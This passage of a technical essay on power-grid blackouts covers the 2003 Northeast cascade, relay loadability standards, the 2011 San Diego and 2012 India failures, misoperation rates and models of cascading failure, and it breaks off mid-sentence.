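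NERC placed all the causes of the blackout before the Sammis-Star trip, reasoning that installed equipment could hardly have stopped the cascade afterwards. The causes it named were FirstEnergy's lack of awareness, FirstEnergy's failure to keep trees clear of its lines, and poor support from the grid operators that oversaw the region. It listed zone 3 relays among other deficiencies that needed more investigation. NERC defined a cause as a condition without which the blackout would not have happened. But the Sammis-Star relay's setting was also in place before the line tripped at 4:05, and nobody can be sure that the blackout would have happened if the relay had had a shorter reach. Leaving the setting off the list of causes therefore depends on a judgement about what operators would have done with the extra time. The regulators still treated the settings as something to fix, and NERC's *PRC-023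 Reference* (2006) required line relays not to trip at or below 150% of a line's rating.

### The surge around Lake Erie

Up to this point the cascade had moved from line to line. At 4:10:36 three lines in south-central Michigan tripped within 0.6 seconds, and a large power station in central Michigan cut its output from 963 to 109 MW. One of the lines reconnected automatically while the voltages on its two sides were 70 degrees out of step, because it had no device to check the difference. The investigators found no sign of damage to nearby generators. In 1977 such a device, set to a limit of 20 degrees, had blocked an important line from reconnecting.

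Two more lines opened north of Detroit, and at 4:10:38.6 a zone 3 relay tripped the last 345 kV line between Cleveland and Pennsylvania. Detroit, Toledo and Cleveland then had only one major connection to the rest of the eastern grid, through Ontario. Power that had reached them from the south and west flowed around the other side of Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan rose from a few hundred megawatts to 3,700 MW in about a second.

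The flow of power then reversed. Toledo and Cleveland separated from Detroit, leaving Detroit with more generation than load, and within about half a second 2,100 MW was flowing east into Ontario. This 5,800 MW swing lowered the voltage and raised the current on lines hundreds of miles away. New York's grid operator, NYISO, had about 3,000 MW of spare generation that afternoon and had received no warning of the events in Ohio.

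On the lines between Pennsylvania and New York, the relays that tripped were mostly zone 1 relays, which act without delay. The two lines from Homer City in Pennsylvania, 177 and 207 miles long, tripped first. At a typical 0.6 ohms a mile, zone 1 reaches about 100 ohms on the longer line, compared with about 1 ohm on the two-mile ties between New York and Ontario. A power swing was therefore far more likely to bring the measured impedance within zone 1 on the long lines.

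At 4:10:45 relays tripped the last major line between New Jersey and New York, which was carrying 4,500 amperes at 79% of normal voltage. The Northeast and most of Ontario were now isolated with too little generation, and the rest of the eastern grid had about 3,700 MW too much. Its frequency was 60.3 Hz, which the remaining generators could tolerate.

The Task Force's simulation, which advanced in steps of a quarter of a cycle, closely matched the recorded data until 4:10:40. For later events, its explanations were the best hypotheses available in 2004. The northeastern island broke into several smaller ones within seconds, and by 4:13 the cascade was over. Underfrequency relays had cut about 25,600 MW of load, with very different results:

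| Area | Load cut automatically | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | at least 1,880 MVA | Cleveland blacked out; automatic reclosing restored most of Toledo |
| Michigan | 2,835 MW | Detroit blacked out |
| Ontario | 7,800 MW | Most of the province blacked out, with 22,500 MW lost |
| New York | 10,648 MW | The east, including New York City, blacked out; about half the load in the west survived |
| Northern New Jersey | 1,324 MVA | Areas still tied to New York City failed with it |
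| New England | 1,098 MW | Most of the region stayed in service |

In New York State's eastern island, load shedding failed to prevent a blackout. NYISO's *Blackout August 14, 2003 Final Report* (2005) gives the shortage of generation there as nearly 7,000 MW. Relays cut 7,115 MW of load, including over 40% of Con Edison's. If the shortage was measured at the moment of separation, that was about as much as was needed. But generators were still tripping, the voltage was swinging violently, and the island also had to supply over 3,200 MW of load in New Jersey and Connecticut that had stayed attached to it. The island was dark by about 4:20.

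The western part of the state had the opposite problem, too much generation. Ontario's large Beck and Saunders hydroelectric stations had separated from most of Ontario but stayed connected to western New York. Their output, combined with the load shedding, raised the western island's frequency to 63.4 Hz. The high frequency tripped several nuclear units there, the last of them when the frequency rose a second time. The Rocky Mountain states had also shed too much load in July 1996.

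### Why more than 508 generators tripped

More than 508 generating units at 265 power stations shut down. About 6% tripped before the line between Cleveland and Pennsylvania opened at 4:10:38.6. Another 10% tripped in the next seven seconds, while the Northeast was separating. The other 84% tripped after that, many while the underfrequency relays were still cutting load.

Most units tripped because of conditions on the grid, with nothing wrong inside the plant. The Task Force sorted the reported reasons and questioned several of the settings:

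| Reported reason | Units | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Low frequency | 10% of units reporting | Should trip only after load shedding has had time to work |
| Low voltage | 6% of units reporting | Often unnecessary; some relays tripped at 90% of normal voltage or above |
| Too much current in the rotor's magnet winding, relative to frequency | 17 | Can trip while an island is recovering; settings needed review |
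| Too little current in that winding (loss of field) | 14 | Can trip on swings that would settle |
| High current | 18, mostly combustion turbines | No judgement on whether they were premature |
| Loss of power supply to the plant's own equipment | at least 17 | Some plants drew this power from the failing grid |
| Loss of fuel supply | 16 gas turbines, about 400 MW | Unexplained |
| No useful information | 40% of units | Impossible to judge |

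The low-voltage trips are the clearest examples of premature trips. Low voltage does not necessarily endanger a generator, although it can affect the pumps and fans that the plant depends on. Motors stall at about 70% of normal voltage, and the switches that start them drop out at about 75%, so the investigators argued that low-voltage relays should be set no higher than 80%. A relay set at 90% disconnected a generator when the grid badly needed its output and the voltage was still well above the level at which motors fail.

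Low-frequency trips are harder to judge individually. The 1,223 MW Perry nuclear unit near Cleveland tripped on low frequency as designed, inside an island that was already failing. A unit that trips earlier, while load shedding is still under way, can cause the collapse of an island that would otherwise have survived. For example, an island with 10,000 MW of load and 8,000 MW of generation can cover its 2,000 MW deficit if its relays can shed 2,500 MW of load. If generators producing 1,000 MW trip before the shedding finishes, the deficit becomes 3,000 MW and the island fails. The rules in 2003 placed the last step of load shedding just above 57.5 Hz, the frequency at which relays could begin to disconnect generators, but many owners had set their generators to trip in ways that did not fit this sequence.

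The Task Force said that premature and uncoordinated generator trips had "precipitated the blackouts in Ontario and New York". It also judged that eastern New York would probably have collapsed anyway, because of the speed of events and the size of the swings. Both statements could be true of different islands, but because the trips of 40% of the units were unexplained, nobody could calculate how much load better settings would have saved. Some of the early trips clearly removed support when it was needed. Generators in Ohio and Michigan had been close to their maximum reactive output as the voltage fell, much like those at McNary in 1996.

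### What stopped the cascade

The swings in voltage and current became smaller as they spread, and beyond some distance they no longer brought relays within their tripping limits. Even on a line with heavy current, a relay did not trip if the voltage was high enough to keep the measured impedance outside its limit. Operators in PJM's area, New York and New England had expected a hot afternoon and had arranged for higher voltages and larger reserves of reactive power than utilities in the Midwest.

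The structure of the grid also helped contain the cascade. PJM's 500 kV network and the 765 kV network of American Electric Power, FirstEnergy's neighbour to the south, had many strong parallel paths that could absorb the surge. American Electric Power's grid had also withstood the tornadoes of April 1965. The 2003 cascade travelled through western Ohio and Michigan, where fewer lines shared the load. Québec escaped almost entirely because it connects to its neighbours mainly through direct-current links, which do not pass on frequency swings the way ordinary lines do.

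Automatic trips then cut the remaining routes. Once the lines between Pennsylvania and New York and those in northern New Jersey had opened, the surge could no longer pass between the failing Northeast and the rest of the eastern grid. A separation at Wawa and Marathon, on the northern shore of Lake Superior, protected the far northwest of Ontario, which stayed connected to Manitoba and Minnesota. The relays that opened these lines were responding to apparent short circuits, as the Sammis-Star relay had, but these trips saved the larger part of the system.

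Most of New England survived as an island. Automatic load shedding helped, but so did a favourable starting balance and operators who understood what was happening. The region had been exporting close to 600 MW to New York, so when the ties opened it had roughly enough generation for its own load. Underfrequency relays cut 1,098 MW of load, and the frequency soon recovered. The voltage then rose too high, and protective relays disconnected equipment that had been supporting it. As customers' machinery came back, the voltage fell again. Operators started all their fast generators by 4:16 and shed another 505 MW by hand by 4:40. Southwestern Connecticut stayed attached to New York for about a minute longer than the rest of New England and lost power.

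Investigators simulated pre-planned schemes to split the grid at chosen boundaries and found that they would have been ineffective that day. No event or symptom would have triggered them early enough, and separating the grid could itself have set off swings as damaging as the ones it was meant to stop. One special scheme did act during the surge. It was designed to disconnect generators in the Maritime provinces if their link to New England failed, but it disconnected 380 MW while the link was still intact.

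### Whether the trips prevented damage

Defenders of automatic trips usually argue that they sacrifice service to save equipment, and that intact equipment makes the outage shorter. The 2003 blackout provides good evidence for this. Most customers had power again within hours, and NYISO restored service across New York in less than 30 hours. Some of New York's fossil-fuel units were becoming thermally unstable, and their operators took them off line before relays did. NYISO said this allowed them to restart quickly. A unit with broken turbine blades would have taken far longer to return to service.

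However, this defence justifies some trips much better than others. For a steam turbine at very low frequency, or a generator out of step with the grid, the danger is immediate and the machine is expensive to replace. When the relay tripped the Sammis-Star line, there was no short circuit to clear, and the risk to the line was heat, which builds up over minutes. If the line had sagged into a tree, its primary relays could have cleared the resulting short circuit, as primary relays had on other lines that afternoon. Keeping the line in service would have put little equipment at risk and might have saved a great deal of load.

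Trips on low voltage at 90% were also poorly justified as protection, for the reasons given above. Some limits on low frequency seem to have had a margin too, since Con Edison's generators kept running beyond the regional council's requirement in 1977 and were not harmed. But this one case does not show how far an owner could safely go with a different turbine.

Equipment that stays connected can also shorten an outage. The western New York island, which included the Niagara and St. Lawrence hydroelectric stations and about 5,700 MW of load, became the starting point for restoring power in both New York and Ontario. Each unnecessary generator trip reduced the chance of more such islands. According to NERC, parts of Ontario had rotating blackouts for up to two weeks, so shutting down safely did not guarantee a quick return to service.

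The Task Force still wanted every generator to have relays against internal faults, loss of field, loss of synchronism and extreme grid conditions, but with limits wide enough to keep the machine connected for as long as that was safe. It described this as balancing the risk to the grid and its customers against the risk to individual assets. The owner who sets a generator's relays pays for a broken turbine, while most of the cost of an unnecessary trip falls on other companies' customers, so owners acting alone have a reason to set the limits too tight.

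## 2004 to 2012: new rules for relay settings, and blackouts in California and India

When the 2003 blackout happened, no authority in the United States could force a utility to change a relay setting, because NERC's standards were voluntary. In February 2004 NERC asked the owners of all lines at 230 kV and above to check their zone 3 relays and, by the end of 2005, correct any that would trip on load in an extreme emergency. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force asked NERC to extend the review to important lines at 115 and 138 kV, and to zone 2 relays that reached as far as zone 3, like those in Michigan.

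### From a request to a binding rule

Congress made the standards enforceable through the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. FERC certified NERC in 2006 as the body that writes them, and the first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. FERC's *Generator Relay Loadability and Revised Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standards* (2014) explains that under section 215, NERC can enforce an approved standard subject to FERC's oversight, and FERC can also enforce it independently.

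NERC's board approved a standard on relay loadability, PRC-023-1, in February 2008. FERC approved it on 18 March 2010, more than six years after the blackout, in Order 733, *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard*. In the same order, FERC told NERC to write further rules, including one for relays that trip during power swings that would have settled by themselves. Utilities and trade groups contested parts of the order, and in February 2011 FERC granted some of their requests for rehearing and denied others.

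The standard covered lines at 200 kV and above, and lines between 100 and 200 kV that planners considered critical. It was meant to keep relays from limiting the load a line can carry, while still requiring them to detect every fault.

### The rule as a formula

NERC's *Standard PRC-023-1* (2008) lets an owner choose any one of thirteen criteria for each end of a line. The basic one requires that the relay not trip at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating, using the rating for a load lasting about four hours. The owner has to check this at 85% of normal voltage, with the current lagging the voltage by 30 degrees. For a distance relay, this means

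$$Z_{\text{limit}}(30^\circ) < \frac{0.85\,V}{\sqrt{3}\times 1.5\,I_{\text{rated}}}$$

where *V* is the line's normal voltage and *I*rated is its rating in amperes. The square root of three converts the voltage between two wires into the voltage between one wire and the ground.

If the 50-ohm line from the earlier examples operates at 345 kV and is rated at 2,000 amperes, the right-hand side is 293,250 / (1.732 × 3,000), or about 56 ohms. A relay with a longest reach of 110 ohms has a limit of 63 ohms at a lag of 30 degrees, so it fails the test. At 85% voltage it would trip at about 2,680 amperes, only 134% of the rating. To pass, the owner would have to shorten the longest reach to about 98 ohms.

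The rule leaves a fair amount of room for emergencies. It requires a relay not to trip until the impedance has fallen to 57% (0.85 / 1.5) of its value at rated load and normal voltage. The Sammis-Star line tripped in 2003 at 76%.

Other criteria suit particular kinds of line. If a line has a 15-minute rating, its owner can base the relay setting on 115% of that rating. For a very long line, the owner can use the maximum power the line could theoretically carry, because its impedance limits the flow well before its wires overheat.

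Applying the rule to real lines still requires guidance. In March 2025, NERC posted a technical reference with example calculations for the current version, PRC-023-6 (NERC, 2026). In July 2026, NERC still listed a guidance document as pending approval.

### Whether a shorter reach weakens backup

Protection engineers objected that a relay with a shorter reach may no longer provide remote backup, which is the purpose of zone 3. If the next line also has an impedance of 50 ohms, its far end is 100 ohms from the relay, within the old limit of 110 ohms but just beyond the new limit of 98 ohms.

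The objection is weaker in a dense grid, because there the old setting did not cover the whole of the next line either. Other lines usually feed current into the same fault, and their current raises the voltage at the relay without passing through it. The relay then measures

$$Z_{\text{measured}} = Z_1 + Z_2\left(1 + \frac{I_{\text{other}}}{I_{\text{relay}}}\right)$$

where *Z*₁ is the impedance of its own line and *Z*₂ the impedance of the next line as far as the fault. If the other lines supply twice as much current as the relay's own line, every ohm of the next line counts three times. The 110-ohm relay then reaches 20 ohms into the next line, and the 98-ohm relay reaches 16. In a sparse grid with long lines and few other sources, the shorter setting gives up more useful coverage.

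One answer is a load-encroachment element. Ordinary load draws almost equal currents on the three wires of a line, usually with a lag below 30 degrees. A short circuit has a much larger lag and usually makes the currents unequal. A computer-based relay can therefore keep its 110-ohm reach but ignore balanced currents whose impedance and lag look like load. On the sample line, an engineer could block zone 3 for lags up to 35 degrees unless the impedance fell below 50 ohms. The relay would pass the test and still detect faults at the end of the next line.

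The blocking element does not help if the grid's reactive flow becomes extreme. At a lag of 45 degrees, which is outside the blocked region, the 110-ohm relay has a limit of about 84 ohms, so with the voltage at 85% it would trip at about 2,000 amperes, the line's ordinary rating. The 98-ohm relay without the element would hold until about 2,250 amperes. The standard tests a relay at a single point, so a relay that passes can still trip on load when the lag is larger than 30 degrees.

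The other option is to put the backup in the substation where the failure occurs. Breaker-failure protection starts a timer when a relay orders a breaker to open. If current is still flowing a fraction of a second later, it opens the neighbouring breakers in the same substation. This protection doesn't depend on impedance measured from far away. A second, independent relay covers the failure of the first. But a dead substation battery could still disable all of this equipment, so some engineers want to keep remote backup too. A second battery reduces that risk but costs more.

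The blackout record understates the value of zone 3, because when zone 3 clears a fault that other equipment missed, there is usually no blackout to investigate. Some backup is clearly necessary, since protection sometimes trips slowly or fails to trip. WECC counted six such cases among 1,223 protection operations in the western grid in the last quarter of 2025, or about one in 200. However, the case for a long reach with no safeguard against load is poor, because load-encroachment elements preserve most of the backup, and where old relays lack them, owners can add local protection.

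### San Diego, 8 September 2011

The next large cascade in the United States began with an overload as well, but transformers tripped first. It started when a 500 kV line between Arizona and Southern California short-circuited and tripped during maintenance. Mirheydar (2012), in *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout Causes and Recommendations*, describes how the power then moved to the smaller lines beneath it, lowering voltages and overloading equipment. The joint inquiry, FERC and NERC's *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (2012), put the whole sequence at 11 minutes:

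| Time (p.m.) | What opened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3:27:39 | 500 kV line from Hassayampa to North Gila, Arizona | Power for San Diego moved to other routes |
| 3:28:16 | Two transformers at Coachella Valley, east of Los Angeles | Overload spread through the Imperial Valley's 92 kV network |
| 3:32:10 | Ramon transformer in the same network | Voltage fell, and more lines, generators and loads tripped |
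| About 3:36 | Transformers around Yuma, Arizona | Yuma separated from the Arizona grid |
| 3:37:55 | Line from El Centro to Pilot Knob | San Diego's imports shifted to the lines from the north |
| 3:38:21 | Five lines running south from the San Onofre nuclear plant | San Diego separated and went dark within seconds |

The first transformers tripped 37 seconds after the line. Their overload relays were set to trip at 127% of the normal rating, close to the emergency rating. As on Sammis-Star, the danger was slow heating, and the relays disconnected the transformers long before anyone could have reduced the load. A settings error had given the relay on the Ramon transformer a much higher limit than its owner intended, and that transformer stayed in service for almost four more minutes.

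PRC-023-1 already contained a remedy for this. It required relays that protect transformers against overload to allow at least 150% of the nameplate rating, or 115% of the highest emergency rating if that is greater, for at least 15 minutes. But the standard did not cover transformers with a low-voltage side below 100 kV, and the low-voltage side at Coachella Valley was 92 kV. FERC's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2012), published six months after the blackout, approved a second version that allowed planners to apply the standard to some equipment below 100 kV.

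Neighbouring control rooms had also left the 92 kV network out of their studies, or modelled it poorly. They did not know that losing one 500 kV line would overload that network, so the grid was not meeting the N-1 criterion that afternoon. Arizona's operators told others that they expected to reconnect the line within minutes. But the device that controlled reconnection had a limit of 60 degrees, and the voltages on the line's two sides were further out of step than that.

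The San Onofre scheme added up the current on the five 230 kV lines leading south from the plant and opened all of them if the total stayed above 8,000 amperes, or about 3,200 MVA. After the El Centro line tripped, the current passed this limit. Another automatic scheme then tripped two generators in Mexico to relieve a different overloaded line, which forced San Diego to import still more from the north. Operators had 26 seconds between the El Centro trip and the separation.

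San Diego, northern Baja California and Yuma now formed an island with too little generation, and automatic load shedding could not keep it running. Both San Onofre reactors also shut down, although the scheme had left them connected to the grid to the north. About 2.7 million customers lost power, some for up to 12 hours. Nearly 1.5 million of them were around San Diego, according to NERC's *September 2011 Southwest Blackout Event*.

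The inquiry found that nobody had studied how the San Onofre scheme would affect the reliability of the wider grid. Its operators classed it as a "safety net", a last resort for rare events, so it did not get the reviews that other schemes received. It may have protected the Los Angeles area, which kept its power. But without a study, its owners could not say whether the separation was necessary or a smaller action would have been enough. One possible smaller action was to shed load automatically when import lines were overloaded, as FERC's staff had recommended after the 1977 blackout. Shedding part of San Diego's load would have reduced the current on the five lines. Opening them cut off the imports altogether, and the island had to make up the whole shortfall at once.

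### India, 30 and 31 July 2012

India's grid failed twice in two days, and both failures began when a zone 3 relay tripped an overloaded line that had no fault. The line ran from Bina to Gwalior in Madhya Pradesh, on the route to Agra. Several other lines were out of service, so this was the only major circuit left between the Western Region, which had surplus power, and the Northern Region, which had a shortage.

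Operators had a warning on 29 July, when heavy flow also caused a near miss at 3:10 p.m., according to a Business Standard report on the national grid operator's initial investigation. State utilities in the north were drawing more power than their schedules allowed, and a pricing system that let them pay for unscheduled power made this easier. Regional control centres asked the state centres to reduce the overdrawing, but the state centres did not do enough.

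At 2:33 a.m. on 30 July the line was carrying about 1,450 MW. For a given power flow, the impedance that a distance relay measures depends on the square of the voltage:

$$Z = \frac{V^2}{P}$$

This ignores reactive power. At the normal 400 kV, 1,450 MW corresponds to about 110 ohms. A 5% drop in voltage reduces the impedance to about 100 ohms, and a 10% drop reduces it to about 89 ohms. A long, heavily loaded line lowers its own voltage, so the load impedance can enter zone 3 without a further increase in power.

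Lai, Zhang and colleagues report in *Lessons Learned from July 2012 Indian Blackout* that the relay tripped under zone 3 conditions and separated the two regions. Power for the north then took a long indirect route through the Eastern Region. The flow began to swing, the lines between east and north tripped, and the Northern Region was left as an island without the power it had been importing.

Automatic load shedding should have been able to save the Northern Region, which had been importing 4,000 to 6,000 MW and had schemes that could nominally cut about 10,000 MW. The schemes did not cut enough, and the region lost about 36,000 MW of load. Only small parts of it kept power. India's official inquiry, the *Report on the Grid Disturbances on 30th July and 31st July 2012*, lists a part of Rajasthan with about 100 MW of load that stayed connected to the Western Region, and a part of Uttar Pradesh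 that stayed connected to the Eastern Region. Engineers restarted power stations with supply from those two regions and from hydroelectric plants that could start without outside power.

At 1 p.m. the next day the same line tripped in the same way. This time the separation occurred farther east, so the Northern, Eastern and North-Eastern Regions collapsed together, with about 48,000 MW of load. In *Report No. 18 of 2014* (2014), India's state auditor, the CAG, gave the disturbances in all three regions the most severe grade, which applies when a region loses at least 40% of its generation or load. The Western Region had a much milder disturbance.

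Operators in the western United States had reduced power transfers before the same trips recurred in July 1996, but in India the flow on the weak link again exceeded 1,000 MW before the second blackout. A different zone 3 setting would probably have kept the line in service longer on both days in India. But it would not have returned the missing lines to service or made the state utilities draw less power, and a weak link that heavily loaded could still have failed in another way.

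### How often relays trip wrongly

In the United States and Canada, owners of protection equipment report wrong trips and failures to trip to NERC. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts 1,085 misoperations among 19,370 protection operations in 2024, a rate of 5.6%. The rate in 2020 was 6.4%. The regional rates below follow from the same counts:

| Region | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Midwest and central plains (MRO) | 8.4% | 6.1% |
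| Northeast (NPCC) | 7.4% | 12.3% |
| Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic (ReliabilityFirst) | 10.9% | 7.3% |
| Southeast (SERC) | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| Texas | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| West (WECC) | 4.7% | 4.5% |

Incorrect settings and relay failures are the leading causes of misoperations both across North America and in the West, where WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report Summary* (2025) attributes 41% of them to incorrect settings. Owners can correct settings without buying new equipment, so much of the remaining problem lies in calculation, checking and record-keeping.

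NERC published its next annual report on 24 June 2026. The summary by the American Public Power Association (2026) covers generator outages, data centres and inverter-based power plants but gives no misoperation rate. Regional figures for 2025 suggest little change. WECC counted 53 misoperations in the last quarter of that year, and in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, Bernhagen projects a rate for the Midwest similar to the previous year's.

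The Northeast's rate rose partly for reasons that have little to do with relays. There were fewer operations in 2024, probably because of milder conditions and better tree clearance. Flooding and repeated trips of the same unrepaired equipment also added to the number of errors.

Misoperations do matter in larger disturbances. Of the 60 transmission-related events that met NERC's reporting criteria in 2024, 34 (57%) involved a misoperation, compared with 46 of 70 in 2023. Some of this association comes from the definition, because the criteria include unexpected outages of several facilities that are contrary to the grid's design, and wrong trips are one of the most common causes of such outages. Even if each of the 34 events had involved a different misoperation, about 97% of the misoperations in 2024 would have caused no reportable event.

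The misoperation rate also covers only some of the trips that spread blackouts. The definition in ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) can include an unneeded trip when there is no fault, so an owner could report a zone 3 trip on heavy load even if the relay acted at its set limit. The Coachella Valley trips would probably not count, because a transformer overload relay that trips at its chosen limit has done what its owner installed it to do. A separation scheme that worked correctly would probably not count either, however large the area it blacked out.

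NERC is preparing an annual analysis of misoperations that examines individual events in depth instead of tracking rates, and plans to publish the first one by the end of 2026.

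## What models of cascading trips show

An official inquiry explains one blackout in detail, but it cannot show how often similar conditions ended harmlessly, or how the same disturbance would have developed with different relay settings. To study these questions, researchers simulate thousands of cascades on the same grid, changing one condition at a time. The simplest models leave out almost all the physics of electricity but still reproduce some features of real blackouts.

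### A cascade reduced to loads and limits

*A Loading-Dependent Model of Probabilistic Cascading Failure* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2005) describes CASCADE, a model with *n* identical components. Each starts with a random load, drawn uniformly between a minimum and a maximum. A disturbance adds the same extra load to every component, and any component whose load passes its limit trips. Each trip then adds a fixed amount of load to all the others. The cascade ends when a round passes without a trip. Load can represent anything that makes the next trip more likely, not just power.

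Suppose five components have a limit of 1 and start at 0.95, 0.88, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30. A disturbance adds 0.06 to each, and every trip adds 0.08 to the rest. The first component reaches 1.01 and trips. Its trip raises the second to 1.02, and the second's trip raises the third to 1.02. The fourth reaches only 0.85, so the cascade stops after three trips. If all five had started 0.05 lower, the same disturbance would have tripped nothing.

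### The propagation rate

If the loads range from 0 to 1 and the limit is 1, an increment *p* pushes roughly a fraction *p* of the components over the limit. With *n* components, each trip therefore causes about *np* further trips on average, which is the propagation rate, *λ*.

Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*, showed that a CASCADE model with many components and small increments behaves almost like a branching process, the mathematics that also describes family trees. If a disturbance trips *θ* components at first, they cause about *θλ* more trips, which cause *θλ*² more, and so on. For *λ* below 1, the expected total is

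$$\theta(1+\lambda+\lambda^2+\dots)=\frac{\theta}{1-\lambda}$$

If each trip causes 0.5 further trips on average, one initial trip leads to an average of 2 trips in total. At a rate of 0.9 the average total is 10, and at 0.95 it is 20. At a rate of 1 or more the average total has no limit, and a cascade may stop only when the grid runs out of components.

At a rate of 0.9, the average cascade has 10 trips, but about 41% of cascades end with the first trip and 64% end within three. A few very long cascades raise the average. An operator who had seen a hundred small disturbances on such a grid could easily conclude that it was safe.

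In one example, Dobson and colleagues gave the model 1,000 components and made the disturbance and each trip add 0.0004 to every load:

| Average starting load (limit = 1) | Propagation rate | Chance that nothing trips | Chance that all 1,000 trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 61% | Practically zero |
| 0.8 | 1 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 14% | 80% |

The rate rises with the load because the loads are then closer together and closer to the limit, so the same increment trips more components. The branching formula is accurate at a rate of 2, where it gives a 79.7% chance of total failure against 79.8% in CASCADE. At a rate of exactly 1, it gives 2.5% against 0.3%, overstating the chance about eightfold.

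Under this formula, utilities can halve the expected damage by preventing half of the initial trips or by lowering the propagation rate from 0.9 to 0.8. Standards such as N-1 mostly deal with the first few trips. Dobson and colleagues proposed also keeping the propagation rate below a chosen maximum, and acknowledged that this would cost money because lines would have to carry less power than they could.

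They also pointed out that many unlikely interactions can be as dangerous as a few likely ones. If each trip has a 0.1% chance of tripping each of 1,000 other components, it causes one more trip on average. The average is the same if each trip has a 10% chance of tripping each of ten neighbours, but an engineer is much more likely to notice those ten interactions. The researchers speculated that controlling a grid over the internet could add many unlikely interactions. Traditional grid controls avoid some of them because engineers deliberately separate the controls by distance, frequency and time scale.

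Outage records allow a rough estimate of the real rate. Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), in *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, used the Bonneville Power Administration's records of 8,864 line outages, which they grouped by timing into 5,227 cascades, or about 1.7 outages per cascade. If every cascade began with one outage, the formula gives a rate of 1 − 1/1.7, or about 0.41. The true average is probably lower, since some cascades began with several outages and some outages were close together by chance. But an average over years can hide much higher rates in the worst hours. In August 2003 the rate must have been above 1 for at least a few seconds.

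### Blackout sizes and the OPA model

When each trip causes one more on average, the branching process predicts that the probability of a cascade with *r* trips falls as *r* to the power −3/2. A cascade of 100 trips is then about 32 times rarer than one of 10 trips. If it does ten times the damage, it contributes about a third as much to the expected damage as the smaller cascade. In a grid far below the critical load, the probability falls exponentially, and large cascades contribute almost nothing to it.

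Real blackouts look more like the critical case. Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, analysed 15 years of North American blackouts and found that the sizes of large blackouts follow a power law with an exponent between −1 and −2.

An exponent of −3/2 seems to overestimate the number of very large blackouts. NERC's records for 1984 to 2006 contain 93 blackouts of more than 300 MW. With an exponent of −3/2, about nine of them should exceed 30,000 MW, and with −2 about one should. Two did, if the August 1996 blackout is counted as 30,390 MW, as Dobson and colleagues do. The finite size of the grid may partly explain why there were fewer than nine. An exponential curve fitted to the ordinary blackouts would make either of the two almost impossible. Carreras, Newman and Dobson caution that the records are too uneven for very precise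 conclusions.

The critical load is a narrow range, so researchers had to explain why a real grid would stay near it. One possible explanation comes from the OPA model, named after Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the university consortium PSERC and the University of Alaska, which simulates a grid on two time scales. Within a single day, the program trips lines at random, reschedules the generators and trips some of the lines that become overloaded, then repeats the calculation. Over simulated years, growing demand uses up the spare capacity until a blackout prompts engineers to strengthen the grid, so the grid keeps returning close to the critical load.

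If utilities learn to prevent small blackouts, they may run the grid closer to its limits and make large ones more likely. This argument depends on upgrades being mainly a response to blackouts. The 2003 blackout did prompt the relay loadability standard, but planners also build lines ahead of demand. Carreras and colleagues found that a sandpile model, the standard example of a system that drifts to its critical point, gave results of the same form as the blackout data. That doesn't settle the matter, because other processes also produce power laws, including storms whose own sizes follow one.

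### Simulated hidden failures

In CASCADE a component trips only when its load passes the limit. *Cascading dynamics and mitigation assessment in power system disturbances*, by Chen, Thorp and Dobson, simulates power flows with hidden failures, the dormant relay defects that tripped healthy lines in 1996. It varies the load on the system and the probability of a defect, among other things. *Risk Assessment of Power System Catastrophic Failures* estimates the probability of such defects step by step. It then applies an event tree, which branches wherever a relay may or may not trip wrongly, to a reduced model of the western grid with 179 buses (connection points for lines, generators and loads).

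The branching formula shows why the same relay defect does more harm on a heavily loaded grid. If each trip exposes six nearby lines, and each of their relays has a 2% chance of tripping wrongly, the defect adds 0.12 to the propagation rate. On a lightly loaded grid, raising the rate from 0.30 to 0.42 increases the expected total number of trips from 1.4 to 1.7. On a heavily loaded grid, raising it from 0.80 to 0.92 increases the total from 5 to 12.5. This agrees with the events of July 1996, when the faulty relay in Wyoming did far less harm on the day with lower power transfers.

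### The few lines behind most cascades

CASCADE treats all components alike, but in a real grid the effects of a trip depend heavily on which line trips. Yang and colleagues simulated the grids of the United States and southern Canada, which together had more than 100,000 lines, under 46 sets of conditions from 2008 to 2013. Each run began by removing three lines at random. The program then recalculated the flows and tripped the line that would overheat first, repeating these two steps until no line was above its rating. When an island formed, the program adjusted generation and, if necessary, cut load to balance it.

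Only 10.8% of the links between substations ever tripped on overload, and about 2% of all links accounted for 85% of these trips. Under a given set of conditions, an average of 48 of the 7,637 lines in Texas and 81 of the 20,397 in the west were vulnerable. For every line that tripped on overload, nearly four others lost power only because the lines feeding them were out.

The vulnerable lines tend to lie in the densely meshed core of the network. A line on a branch connected to the rest of the grid through a single substation hardly ever overloads, because power from elsewhere cannot reroute through it. In one Texas case with 5,000 simulated cascades, rerouting alone accounted for 2,222 of the 2,257 overload trips. Cascades that cut off at least 300 MW usually started closer to the vulnerable lines than smaller cascades did.

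The researchers compared the model with real outages in the west. The simulated distribution of cascade sizes, measured in lines lost, agreed well with the Bonneville records, and the largest real cascade was not unusual under the model (p = 0.42). For power lost, the comparison with NERC's 93 large blackouts gave a p-value of 0.07, so the model narrowly avoided rejection at the usual 5% level.

A utility could use such results to strengthen the lines that have overloaded before, although this might move the weakness elsewhere. It would also have to look at lines in groups. *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (2017), by the same three researchers, identifies large groups of lines that tend to fail in the same cascades. Ten lines that each fail in 1% of cascades would practically never all fail together if their failures were independent, but would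 do so in one cascade out of a hundred if they always failed as a group.

### Trips while the grid is still swinging

Yang's program lets the grid settle after each trip before it looks for the next overload. Real power flows overshoot first, much as a spring does when someone suddenly hangs a weight on it. Schäfer, Witthaut and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamically induced cascading failures in supply networks*, calculated the flows continuously and tripped any line as soon as its flow passed its limit. They found that the peak flow on a line is approximately

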